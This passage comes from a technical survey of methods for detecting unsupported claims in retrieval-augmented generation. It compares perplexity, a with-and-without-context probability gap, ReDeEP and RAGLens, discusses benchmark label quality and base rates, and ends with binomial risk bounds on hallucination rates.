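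*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov et al., 2026) tested uncertainty scores, computed from Qwen3-4B's own probabilities, on answers that the model had written. The three best scores had AUROCs of 0.588 to 0.674, and combining several scores raised the AUROC to only 0.690. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.784, and the model itself, fine-tuned as a judge, reached 0.870. The advantage of the uncertainty scores is that they need little or no labelled data.

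### When unsupported answers look safer

Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, found that perplexity can work well, fail, or point in the wrong direction, depending on the test. They ran each of four open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on two question sets, HotpotQA and SQuAD.

In the first test, each model wrote ordinary answers and answers with one unsupported change, such as a different name, date or number, or a plausible extra detail. An LLM judge confirmed that the changed answers were unsupported. The researchers then matched the two groups by word count so that a detector could not tell them apart by length. After matching, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.530, while perplexity reached 0.81 to 0.91. Perplexity beat the best of three text-based methods, one of which was LettuceDetect, in all eight combinations, and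 beat semantic entropy in six.

These results probably overstate how well perplexity detects hallucinations. The models made the changes because they were instructed to, so the same model should assign the changed words a low probability when it scores the answer without that instruction. When a model hallucinates without being instructed to, it writes words to which it assigns a high probability.

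The second test used such unprompted errors. The system retrieved only one passage per question, and LLM judges labelled 100 answers in each combination. In two combinations the AUROC fell far below 0.5:

| Model and questions | Unsupported | Supported | AUROC of perplexity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 71 | 29 | 0.285 | 0.180–0.400 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 93 | 7 | 0.200 | 0.069–0.398 |

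An AUROC of 0.200 is below the chance level of 0.5 and means that, in about 80% of pairs of one supported and one unsupported answer, the unsupported answer has the lower perplexity. An operator who flagged answers with high perplexity would therefore tend to flag the supported ones first.

Ansari and Agrahari give two reasons for the reversal. First, when the only passage lacks the decisive fact, the model may supply a plausible answer from memory and assign it a high probability. Second, in some responses the model declined to answer but repeated names from the question that the passage did not support. The labelling rule counted these refusals as hallucinations, but some would not count under the definition of Y, so the rule may have caused part of the reversal.

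With two passages, higher perplexity again indicated higher risk, with an AUROC of 0.754 for Gemma and 0.757 for Qwen. With four passages, the AUROC was about 0.83 for both. The AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA improved much less, staying between 0.620 and 0.663 with two to four passages. An operator can't fix the problem by reversing the score, because the reversed score would fail as soon as retrieval improved.

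The size of the change is uncertain. The 0.200 is based on only seven supported answers, and the one-passage results come from a separate run from those for two to four passages. The researchers also repeated the one-passage test with five random samples and found that AUROC tended to be lower when more answers were unsupported (a rank correlation of −0.805), so a single sample can exaggerate or hide the failure. The two LLM judges agreed on 99.8% of the one-passage labels, but they could make the same mistakes.

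Finally, the researchers scored 875 question-answering responses from RAGTruth. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.584 across the four models and 0.515 for Gemma, which is close to chance. These errors also arose without prompting, so 0.584 is probably a better guide to ordinary use than 0.81 to 0.91. However, other models had written the RAGTruth answers, so perplexity measured how surprising the answers were to a model that hadn't written them. Parchiev and colleagues report no uncertainty scores for RAGTruth because they consider scores from a substitute model a poor match for the original model's uncertainty.

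Ansari and Agrahari also combined perplexity, two other measures of token probability, and the distance between the embeddings of the answer and the retrieved text. This raised the average AUROC on RAGTruth to 0.643. On the prompted edits, it cut the average calibration error from 0.072 to 0.035 but left discrimination about the same. With thresholds that made at least 95% of flags correct, the combined score caught a median of 29.7% of the unsupported answers and perplexity alone caught 36.6%, so both missed most hallucinations even in the test that suited perplexity best.

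### Comparing the answer with and without the retrieved text

A detector can reduce the influence of memory by calculating the answer's probability twice, once with D in the prompt and once without. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, defines the gap for a sentence y with T tokens as

gap(y) = (1/T) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | with D) − log p(yₜ | without D)].

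The answer's earlier words stay in place both times. A large positive gap means D made the sentence much more likely. A gap near zero means the sentence was about as likely without D, and a negative gap means D made it less likely. The detector uses −gap as its score. FRANQ also removes the passages, but to estimate truth rather than support.

With made-up average token probabilities, the refund answer would look like this:

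| Claim | With the policy | Without it | Perplexity with the policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund within 30 days | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| 2. Refund on sale items | 0.10 | 0.30 | 10.00 | −1.10 |
| 3. Refund to the card | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 0.18 |
| 4. Coat qualifies on 20 March | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.92 |

Perplexity makes the card claim look safer than the coat claim, although only the coat claim is supported. The gap ranks them correctly, because the policy hardly changes the probability of the card claim.

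Earlier researchers had used this comparison on whole summaries and answers. Bouke applied it to single sentences and tested it against trained detectors on the same inputs, using six open models to calculate the probabilities. On RAGTruth, the gap detected unsupported sentences with an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745, compared with 0.597 to 0.666 for perplexity.

Bouke also scored whole answers. With the 14-billion-parameter model, scoring each answer by its lowest sentence gap gave an AUROC of 0.814. Averaging the gap over the answer, which can hide a single invented sentence, gave 0.736. The difference was not statistically significant for smaller models.

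A more elaborate version splits D into five chunks, removes each in turn, and trains a small classifier on the changes, together with perplexity and length. The next table compares both versions with other detectors by sentence-level AUROC, using probabilities from the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Detector | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
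| Elaborate version | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| LLM judge, 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judge was the most accurate on every collection. On RAGTruth, adding the sensitivity measurements improved neither the judge nor MiniCheck run on all of D.

The gap's main advantage is that it needs no trained detector and requires labels only to choose a threshold. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it used about 1/47 of the judge's computation, but its AUROC was 0.717. MiniCheck reached 0.831 with 1.7 times the computation of this small version, so an operator who can use MiniCheck has little reason to prefer the gap.

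The elaborate version also shows which chunk mattered most to each sentence. Three annotators checked 120 supported sentences and found that this chunk fully supported 58% of them and at least partly supported 82.5%. A reviewer could start reading at that chunk but couldn't rely on it as a citation.

The gap measures dependence on D, which is not quite the same as support. If D says that Paris is the capital of France and the model already learned this in training, removing D changes little and the detector may flag a supported sentence. Bouke suggests that this explains the poor results on RAGBench, where models could often answer without the retrieved text. The detector may also miss invented sentences. For example, any text about refunds makes other sentences about refunds more likely, including invented ones. If two chunks contain the same fact, removing either one alone may have little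 effect.

### ReDeEP: attention to the text and additions from memory

ReDeEP examines the model's internal computations for signs of the same contrast between retrieved text and memory. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, updating a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that it uses to predict the next token. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network adds to the result. Earlier research suggests that the feed-forward networks store much of what a model learned in training.

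Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, turn this into two measurements for each token of the answer:

1. The external context score measures use of D. For one attention head, the method finds the 10% of retrieved tokens that received the most attention and averages their final hidden states. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the final hidden state of the answer token.
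2. The parametric knowledge score measures additions from memory. The method converts the hidden state just before and just after a feed-forward network into probabilities for the next token. The score is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, so it is high when the network changes the prediction a lot.

With E for the external context score and P for the parametric knowledge score, the hallucination score for a token is

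H = α Σ P − β Σ E,

where the sums cover the layers and heads most closely related to hallucination, and the positive weights α and β come from a regression on labelled answers. Averaging H over the tokens gives the score for the answer. In the refund example, a low E and a high P at the words "sale items" would suggest that the model wrote them from habit and not from the policy. A second version compares chunks instead of tokens and was more accurate on two of the three models tested.

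In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads had a higher average external context score on supported answers than on hallucinated ones. Disturbing the relevant heads and strengthening the relevant feed-forward networks affected the model's predictions of supported answers more than the same changes elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the heads usually find the right passage but the model loses the information as it writes, while the later feed-forward networks add too much from memory. The experiment shows that these parts affect how the model uses D, but it is weaker evidence that they cause any particular hallucination, since the two scores are only rough proxies for "context" and "memory".

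On RAGTruth, the better version of ReDeEP for each model had an AUROC of 0.746 for Llama-2-7B, 0.824 for Llama-2-13B and 0.752 for Llama-3-8B. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity reached just 0.509, but RAGAS, which uses only the text, reached 0.729. ReDeEP assumes that the retrieved text is accurate and relevant, so it targets misused evidence more than missing evidence.

### RAGLens: features that signal an invented detail

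ReDeEP starts from a theory of what goes wrong, whereas RAGLens searches the model's activations for anything that predicts the labels. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, turn the features into a score in four steps:

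1. Run the question, the retrieved text and the answer through the model, and convert the hidden state at each answer token into features.
2. For each feature, keep its highest value anywhere in the answer, so that one suspicious word is enough to register.
3. Using labelled answers, keep the 1,000 features that reveal most about whether an answer is hallucinated.
4. Fit a curve for each feature, add up the curves' values for the answer, and convert the total into a probability.

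If zⱼ is the highest value of feature j, the last step is

log(S ÷ (1 − S)) = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(zⱼ),

where b is a constant and fⱼ is the fitted curve. Since the contributions simply add up, an operator can see which features raised the score and at which words. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B becomes active before unsupported numbers and times, as in "at the age of" when the source gives no age. Another is active on words closely based on the source and lowers the score.

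In one example, when the researchers suppressed the feature for unsupported numbers, the model still invented an age. When they strongly amplified it, the model wrote "an unspecified age". The feature may therefore indicate that a detail is missing rather than cause the model to invent it.

RAGLens reached an AUROC of 0.841 on RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B and 0.896 on those from Llama-2-13B, well above ReDeEP's scores. RAGLens does less well on tasks it wasn't trained on. A version for Llama-2-7B had an AUROC of 0.819 on summaries when trained on summaries, but only 0.539 when trained on descriptions of restaurants. An operator would therefore need to train it on labelled answers similar to those the system will produce.

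### What each method needs to access

Many companies use models through an interface that returns text, and sometimes token probabilities, but no hidden states.

| Method | What it needs | Use with a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probability of each answer token | Only if the provider returns probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | Several samples and their probabilities | Same limit, though counting the groups needs only text |
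| Self-consistency | Several samples | Yes |
| Gap with and without D | Probabilities of a fixed answer under two prompts | Yes, with a separate open model |
| Hu and colleagues' tracing | Internal computations | Not on the closed model itself |
| ReDeEP | Attention weights and hidden states | Not on the closed model itself |
| RAGLens | Hidden states, a sparse autoencoder for the model, and labelled answers | Not on the closed model itself |

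An operator can work around these limits by giving the question, the retrieved text and the closed model's answer to an open model and measuring that model instead. Xiong and colleagues show that RAGLens can judge text from other models in this way. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues at the company Pegasi AI, 2025) uses scores similar to ReDeEP's. A version of *InterpDetect* for financial questions computes these scores from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, and reports that the resulting classifiers also work on answers from GPT-4.1-mini.

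A substitute model's activations show how it processes the finished answer, not how the closed model produced it. The method is therefore effectively another text-based detector and should be compared with the others. In Parchiev and colleagues' tests on RAGTruth, the best classifiers trained on Qwen3-4B's activations had AUROCs of 0.880 for question answering, 0.828 for summaries and 0.853 for restaurant descriptions. The same model fine-tuned as a judge reached 0.935, 0.918 and 0.934, so with enough labelled answers, training the open model to judge whether answers were supported worked better than reading its activations.

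## Why support is hard to check

Even detectors that read all of D miss many hallucinations or flag many supported answers. Sometimes this happens because support depends on a single word or on sentences that are far apart. The test can also be the cause, if its labels are wrong or its hallucinations are unlike real ones.

### Small changes in meaning

A hallucinated sentence can repeat nearly every word of its source. The scope and negation examples below come from Yu and colleagues, and the other two come from the annotation guidelines in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*.

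| What changed | Retrieved text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Docter" says the sequel could surprise audiences | Pete Docter, Pixar's chief creative officer, says so |
| Number | A page dated 1 August 2024 gives "today's" share price as 39.53 | The price on 8 August 2024 is 39.53 |
| Scope | Only new users are eligible | The policy applies to all users |
| Negation | Users must verify their identity | Verification is not required |

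The share-price answer has the right company and the right price, so a detector has to check the date of the page to find the error. Detectors can easily miss such changes. The span detector described earlier, for example, found most of the text in obvious additions but little of the text in obvious contradictions.

### Support spread over several passages

Another claim in Yu and colleagues' example, that verified new users can extend their free trial once, by seven days, is true but looks unsupported when a detector reads the source two sentences at a time. One sentence of the source limits the extension to the free trial, another limits it to new users who verify their identity, and a third gives its length. No chunk contains all three facts, so the detector labels the claim as absent from each one. It would have to check the claim against the whole text to find the support.

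If the search returns only two of the three sentences, the retrieved text does not support the claim, even though the company's documents do. Flagging the claim is then correct, and the error is in the search.

### Searches in several steps

In agentic RAG, the model writes notes between searches, and those notes shape its next query. Suppose a customer asks what she can get for returning a coat she bought on sale. The model misreads the policy and notes that sale items qualify for store credit. It then searches for how long store credit lasts, finds a page that says 12 months, and tells her she can have store credit for 12 months. The answer follows from the note and the new page, but the policy doesn't support the note.

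Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, argues that detectors that check one step at a time will miss errors carried over from earlier steps. If cᵢ is the output of step i, the detector accepts cᵢ₊₁ when the probability that cᵢ supports it exceeds a threshold. If the model invents a claim and then reasons correctly from it, the later steps all pass. These errors can start with a false document, a wrong inference from an accurate one, manipulated data in the model's memory, or a tentative note that later steps treat as certain.

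The argument depends on the detector comparing each step only with the one before. The model's notes are not evidence under the definition of D, so checking the final answer against the retrieved passages can still catch the claim about store credit. This check is harder than usual because the invented note led the search to a page about store credit, and a careless judge may take that page as confirmation that the customer can get it.

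Mishra's detector, CHARM, compares each step with the passages from the first search, looks for sudden shifts in meaning and tracks the model's stated confidence. It reportedly detects 89.4% of these chains with a false alarm rate of 5.3%, but nobody else has tested it. Mishra defines an error by the correct answer rather than by the retrieved text. Comparing every step with the first search could also penalise information that the model properly found in a later search.

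### Long retrieved text and TRIVIA+

Mishra and colleagues note that models often overlook relevant text in the middle of a long context. Long contexts also take people a long time to annotate, so most test sets avoid them. The longest context in RAGTruth's question-answering portion has 2,800 characters. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* introduces TRIVIA+, a collection with contexts of up to 94,000 characters, with a median of 2,800 and a mean of 9,300.

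The researchers, most of them at Amazon, built it in four steps:

1. They took questions and reference texts from five existing collections: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO, CovidQA and DROP.
2. A commercial model, which they could not name for legal reasons, answered the questions. They kept those where its answer had almost no words in common with the collection's reference answer (below 0.1 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1).
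3. Two open models, Gemma-7b and Mixtral 8x7B, answered the same questions.
4. Annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (such as a remark that makes no claim about the question).

Eighteen people labelled the data after two rounds of training. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sample, and up to four more joined if they disagreed. The researchers then removed the least reliable annotators and had three people label each remaining sample. A majority vote decided each sentence's label, and one contradicted or unmentioned sentence made the whole answer a hallucination, as in the definition of Y. Of the 3,224 answers, 1,123 (35%) were hallucinations. Across datasets, the rate ranged from 14% on CovidQA to 50% on DROP, which requires reasoning over paragraphs. Across models, it ranged from 18% for the commercial model to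 43% for Mixtral.

The next table shows the main baselines. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published precision, detection rates and accuracy on the 645 test answers.

| Detector | HaluEval F1 | RAGTruth questions F1 | TRIVIA+ F1 | TRIVIA+ detection rate | TRIVIA+ false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.614 | 83.5% | 47% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 | 72.8% | 23% |
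| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 | 82.1% | 29% |
| Same judge, shown three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.692 | 84.8% | 32% |
| Same judge, automatically improved prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.670 | 82.6% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on each collection | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 | 77.2% | 30% |

The plain judge did best on TRIVIA+, although the researchers gave SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model an advantage by choosing these two methods' thresholds on the test answers. ReDeEP, which uses a model's internal computations, had an AUROC of only about 0.60. It ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the answers because its attention data grow with the square of the text's length.

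All these detectors had lower F1 scores on long contexts. The judge's score fell from 0.712 on contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on those over 5,000, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.725 to 0.504. But hallucinations were also rarer in the long contexts (27.8%, compared with 40.0%), which lowers F1 even if a detector works equally well. If each detector's detection and false alarm rates stayed at their overall values, this difference alone would lower F1 by about 0.09. That accounts for the judge's whole decline but less than half of the fine-tuned model's. Long text clearly hurt the fine-tuned model, whose training left out the longest 16% of samples, but the evidence that it hurt the judge is weak.

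### What selecting low-overlap answers leaves out

The overlap filter gave the annotators more hallucinations to find, but it also changed which kinds they saw. If the reference answer is "within 30 days of purchase" and the model writes "within 40 days of purchase", the overlap is high and the filter drops the question. TRIVIA+ therefore probably contains too few of these small errors, which are the hardest to notice.

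The researchers acknowledge this risk but report that detectors did about equally well at different levels of overlap. For example, the fine-tuned model had an AUROC of 0.775 on answers with overlap below 0.01 and 0.723 on those between 0.01 and 0.1. Both groups are below the cutoff, so the comparison doesn't show how well detectors would do on the answers the filter removed. If anything, the small difference suggests that answers with higher overlap are harder for detectors.

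The kinds of hallucination also differ. The published detection rates imply that about 197 of the 224 hallucinated test answers contained a contradiction and about 27 contained only additions, whereas most hallucinations in RAGTruth's question answering are additions. The difference is partly due to the labelling rule, which counts an answer with both kinds as contradicted. With only 27 addition-only answers, there is little evidence about which kind is easier to detect.

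### Prompted and natural hallucinations

*HaluEval* (2023) contains 30,000 hallucinated samples that a language model was prompted to write, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summaries. Generating samples this way takes far less work than finding natural errors, and each sample is already labelled. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B reached an F1 of 99.6% on the question-answering samples, but only 67.1% on natural hallucinations in RAGTruth and 66.3% on those in TRIVIA+. Elsewhere, the paper reporting these scores gives the range for natural hallucinations as 66–69%.

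The wrong answers are easy to recognise by their length, without checking support. According to *Chainpoll* (2023), they average 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers have fewer than 25 characters, but only 5% of the hallucinated ones do. A rule that flags answers of 25 characters or more would detect 95% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag 10% of the correct answers. Its F1 would be about 0.93, higher than that of every detector in the table except the fine-tuned model.

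The judge had no training on HaluEval, so it could not learn this shortcut. It detected 87% of the hallucinations in HaluEval with a false alarm rate of about 24%, compared with 82% and 29% on TRIVIA+. More than half of the difference in its F1 comes from HaluEval's higher share of hallucinations (50% versus 35%). The prompted errors are almost trivial to detect for a classifier trained on them, but only slightly easier than those in TRIVIA+ for a judge that reads the source.

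Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report a similar shortcut in *PARALLAX*, where word overlap alone gives an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Their score compares the hallucinated answer with the correct one. A live detector would not have the correct answer, so *Chainpoll*'s figures are better evidence. They also found that 22 detectors performed close to chance on 500 RAGTruth answers, with AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.57. Other researchers have reached much higher scores on RAGTruth with similar methods, so the setup may explain the low scores.

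Asking a model to hallucinate also creates labelling errors, because the model may fail to do so and the answers labelled correct may contain natural hallucinations. But test sets of natural hallucinations can also have shortcuts. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that incorrect answers tend to be longer even when the model was not asked to produce them, and that length alone often detected them as well as more elaborate methods did. Any detector should therefore have to beat a simple length rule on the same data.

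### Inferences that people judge differently

People often disagree about how far a reader may go beyond the words of a source. TRIVIA+'s guidelines accept "The company handles fulfillment logistics" when the article says the company will pick, pack and ship products. They reject the claim about Docter's job because the article does not mention the job. Annotators may look up general terms but not facts about particular people or events, and two careful readers could draw that line differently.

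*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) separates claims that depend on outside knowledge from claims with ambiguous wording. More precise rules can settle many of the claims that depend on outside knowledge, but an ambiguous sentence may have no single correct label. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists looked for such ambiguity in meeting summaries. After two experts had reviewed the decisions, chance-corrected agreement on which sentences were ambiguous was about 0.73, still short of full agreement.

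For hallucination labels, published agreement varies widely:

| Collection | Published agreement |
|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 91.8% on whole responses, 78.8% on highlighted spans |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.46, corrected for chance |
| FaithBench | Low on its "benign" and "questionable" labels |

Niu and colleagues report 91.8% agreement between RAGTruth's annotators. Corrected for chance, this would be about 0.82 if the annotators marked about 35% of responses as hallucinated, the share in the test set. Chance-corrected agreement for TRIVIA+ is much lower, at 0.46, probably in part because its contexts are longer. After training, individual TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time.

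High agreement does not guarantee correct labels. If two annotators were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 91.8% agreement would mean each was right about 96% of the time. But the later relabelling of RAGTruth suggests that the annotators' mistakes were not independent.

### The best score that imperfect labels allow

Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of hallucinated answers and 10% of supported ones. Of 1,000 answers, 350 are hallucinated, and a perfect detector flags exactly those. The annotators label 315 of them as hallucinated, along with 65 supported answers, so the detector's F1 against the labels is 630 ÷ 730, or 0.86. If only 50 answers were hallucinated, the same detector would have an F1 of 0.47, because most of the answers labelled as hallucinated would be supported. In either case, a detector could score higher only by repeating some of the annotators' mistakes.

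Annotators can also apply a looser rule than the one they were given. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open models judge each sentence of summaries from four test sets. The researchers then compared rejecting a summary for a single bad sentence with averaging the verdicts on all its sentences. The average correlated better with the test set's labels for all five models on two sets, and for three of the five on the other two. The researchers conclude that annotators often accept a summary that is mostly right.

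However, one of the two clearest cases, HaluEval's set of summaries, provides little evidence about annotators because its labels come from how the samples were made. The other, a set of summaries called AggreFact-Other, is better evidence. In a sample of its summaries that people had accepted but all five models had faulted, a reviewer confirmed that 22 of 28 flagged sentences were unsupported. With labels like these, a detector scores better if it overlooks a single unsupported sentence, which is what Y is meant to count. Labelling each sentence or span, as TRIVIA+ and RAGTruth do, avoids much of the problem.

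Annotators disagree more when they mark exact spans. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, used 154 English samples on which several people had marked the hallucinated words. They scored each person's marks against the majority of the others, as they would score a detector's output. The average F1 was 0.65 for characters and 0.29 for spans with identical boundaries. A detector with an exact-span F1 of 0.29 could therefore be doing as well as a person.

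### Labels from a language model

Because human labels are expensive, TRIVIA+ tested the effect of mistakes in a test set's labels. One alternative set of labels used the judge's own verdicts, which were right 74.9% of the time. In the others, about 15% of the labels were wrong.

| Labels used for testing | F1 of the judge with three examples | F1 of the fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 0.692 | 0.663 |
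| Verdicts of the plain judge | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting votes of selected annotators | 0.682 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting votes chosen at random | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.613 | 0.620 |

A judge looked nearly perfect when graded against verdicts from its own model, because the judge and the verdicts shared the same mistakes. An operator who labels a test set with one model and then uses that model as the detector would overestimate the detector's accuracy for the same reason.

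Mistakes in training labels had a smaller effect. They reduced the fine-tuned model's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643 and hardly affected the judge given three examples.

### When hallucinations are rare

Consider a detector with a detection rate of 67% and a false alarm rate of 7%. These are realistic figures, as the fine-tuned Mistral-7B had rates of 70% and about 9% on RAGTruth's questions. Out of 10,000 answers, it would produce these flags:

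| Share of answers hallucinated | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,010 | 490 | 80% |
| 20% | 1,340 | 560 | 71% |
| 5% | 335 | 665 | 34% |
| 1% | 67 | 693 | 9% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but at 5% there are far fewer hallucinations to find and more supported answers that could cause a false alarm. The lower rates are plausible in practice, since the collections in *RAGBench* (2024) have hallucination rates of 1% to 20%, according to labels that a language model produced.

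At a 5% hallucination rate, a detector that caught every hallucination but kept its 7% false alarm rate would still be right in only 43% of its flags. To be right in 80% of them at its original detection rate, it would need a false alarm rate below 0.9%. Even at the rates Mishra reports for CHARM, fewer than half of its flags would be correct if 5% of search chains contained an error.

Unflagged answers do become safer as hallucinations become rarer. When 30% of all answers are hallucinated, 13% of unflagged answers are too. When 5% of all answers are hallucinated, only 1.8% of unflagged answers are. An operator who shows customers only unflagged answers may find that acceptable, but at that rate staff reviewing flagged answers would spend two-thirds of their time on supported ones.

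### Are stronger judges closing the gap?

Detection rates give some reason for optimism. In the newest result on RAGTruth, from Liu and colleagues in October 2026, gpt-6-sol missed only 5.9% of hallucinated answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 14% on RAGTruth's questions in the TRIVIA+ study, but the comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts and portions of the collection. The main remaining weakness of gpt-6-sol is its false alarm rate of 28.8%. *LEMON* (2026) describes the same imbalance in an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, which labelled new answers to RAGTruth's questions. In a manual check, most of the spans it flagged were genuine hallucinations, clear misses were rare, and most of its errors were false alarms.

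Some of those false alarms may be the annotators' mistakes. Yu and colleagues relabelled RAGTruth's test set and found 1.68 times as many hallucinations. If that ratio applies to whole answers, about 640 of the 1,732 answers originally labelled as supported were hallucinated. The model gpt-6-sol flagged 498 of the 1,732, but nobody has published how many of those are among the 640. LettuceDetect's precision rose when Yu and colleagues tested it with the new labels.

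Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of labelled news summaries. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on the first set and 55 of 63 on the second. With the corrected labels, Gemini's accuracy on the first set rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

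These gains are probably overstated. The reviewers saw the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them, and they did not recheck cases where both models agreed with the original label. Even so, the two reviewers initially disagreed on 12% to 17% of the disputed cases, so some of these cases may have no clear answer.

Good checks are also becoming cheaper. Checking all 2,675 RAGTruth answers cost Liu and colleagues $10.97 with gpt-6-sol and 9 cents with pplx, which had the same balanced accuracy. They also tried a cascade, in which the best inexpensive model passes its least confident cases to the next. On three of the five kinds of hallucination, the cascade improved balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single inexpensive model. They used the same test data to choose how many cases to pass on, so the improvement may be smaller on other data.

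The judges have improved most at finding hallucinations, but checking a system that rarely hallucinates requires a lower false alarm rate. At a 5% hallucination rate, gpt-6-sol would need a false alarm rate of about 1.2% for 80% of its flags to be right. pplx is closer to that level, with a false alarm rate of 3.2%, but it misses nearly a third of the hallucinations. RAGTruth's answers come from models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and newer models may make subtler mistakes. Confirming a false alarm rate near 1% would require labels that wrongly mark far fewer than 1% of supported answers as hallucinated, and nothing in the agreement figures for RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ suggests that their labels are that accurate.

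## What makes this failure suitable for a risk bound

A detector classifies a single answer after the system has written it, while a risk bound is an upper limit on how often a failure happens, for example "at most 5% of answers contain an unsupported claim, with 95% confidence". Operators can bound the hallucination rate without a detector by having people label a random sample of answers. To get a bound from a detector, someone must first measure how many hallucinations it misses.

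*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) also distinguishes detecting failures from limiting how often they occur. Its example is a model that hallucinates in 10% of its answers and gives every answer the same confidence. Any confidence threshold would accept all of the answers or none, so the hallucination rate among accepted answers could not fall below 10%, even if the confidence were perfectly calibrated.

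The argument for bounding hallucination, as Y defines it, has five premises:

1. The event either happens or does not, so an operator can count it.
2. A person can judge it from a stored record of the question q, the retrieved text D and the answer r.
3. It is common enough to appear in a sample of a few hundred answers.
4. Trials are cheap and harm nobody.
5. The system can lower the rate by declining questions, filtering answers or retrieving more text.

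If all five conditions hold, an operator can measure the failure rate, put an upper bound on it, change the system if the bound is too high, and measure again. Other failures often meet only some of these conditions. For instance, whether an answer harmed a customer depends on what the customer did next, which is not in the record.

### A yes-or-no event

Each answer is either hallucinated (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), so the number of hallucinated answers in a random sample follows a binomial distribution. But Y does not measure severity, so a 5% ceiling on the hallucination rate does not show how many hallucinated answers would cost the shop money.

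The shop can recover some of this information by bounding a second event. Mohandas gives each kind of error k a weight wₖ and adds up the weights for each answer:

C = Σₖ wₖHₖ,

where Hₖ is 1 if the answer contains error k and 0 otherwise. The second event is that C exceeds a limit τ. Suppose a false promise of money has a weight of 10, three lesser kinds of error have a weight of 1 each, and τ is 5. Then only answers with a false promise count. The shop has to fix the weights and the limit before it sees the labels, or it could choose them to get a low count. The serious event is also rarer than Y, so a useful ceiling on it takes more trials.

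### From a count to a ceiling

Suppose people label n randomly chosen answers and find that k are hallucinated. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the true rate at which a count of k or lower would have only a 5% chance. If k is 0 and the true rate is p, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 answers, the bound solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 1.0%.

For higher counts, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which any statistics package can compute. Hoeffding's inequality has a simpler formula:

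p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/0.05) ÷ 2n).

| Hallucinated answers | Observed rate | Clopper–Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 15 of 300 | 5% | 7.6% | 12.1% |
| 150 of 3,000 | 5% | 5.7% | 7.2% |

Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for a simple count. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it must also hold for quantities that vary much more than a rare yes-or-no event. The 95% confidence level means that the method gives an upper bound below the true rate in at most one sample in twenty.

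Both formulas assume independent trials. Suppose the 300 answers come from 30 conversations of ten answers each, and in every conversation either all the answers are hallucinated or none are. The operator has only 30 independent trials, and a sample with no hallucinations gives a bound of 9.5% instead of 1.0%. Sampling one answer per conversation avoids the problem. The operator must also choose the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the count looks good would make the bound too low.

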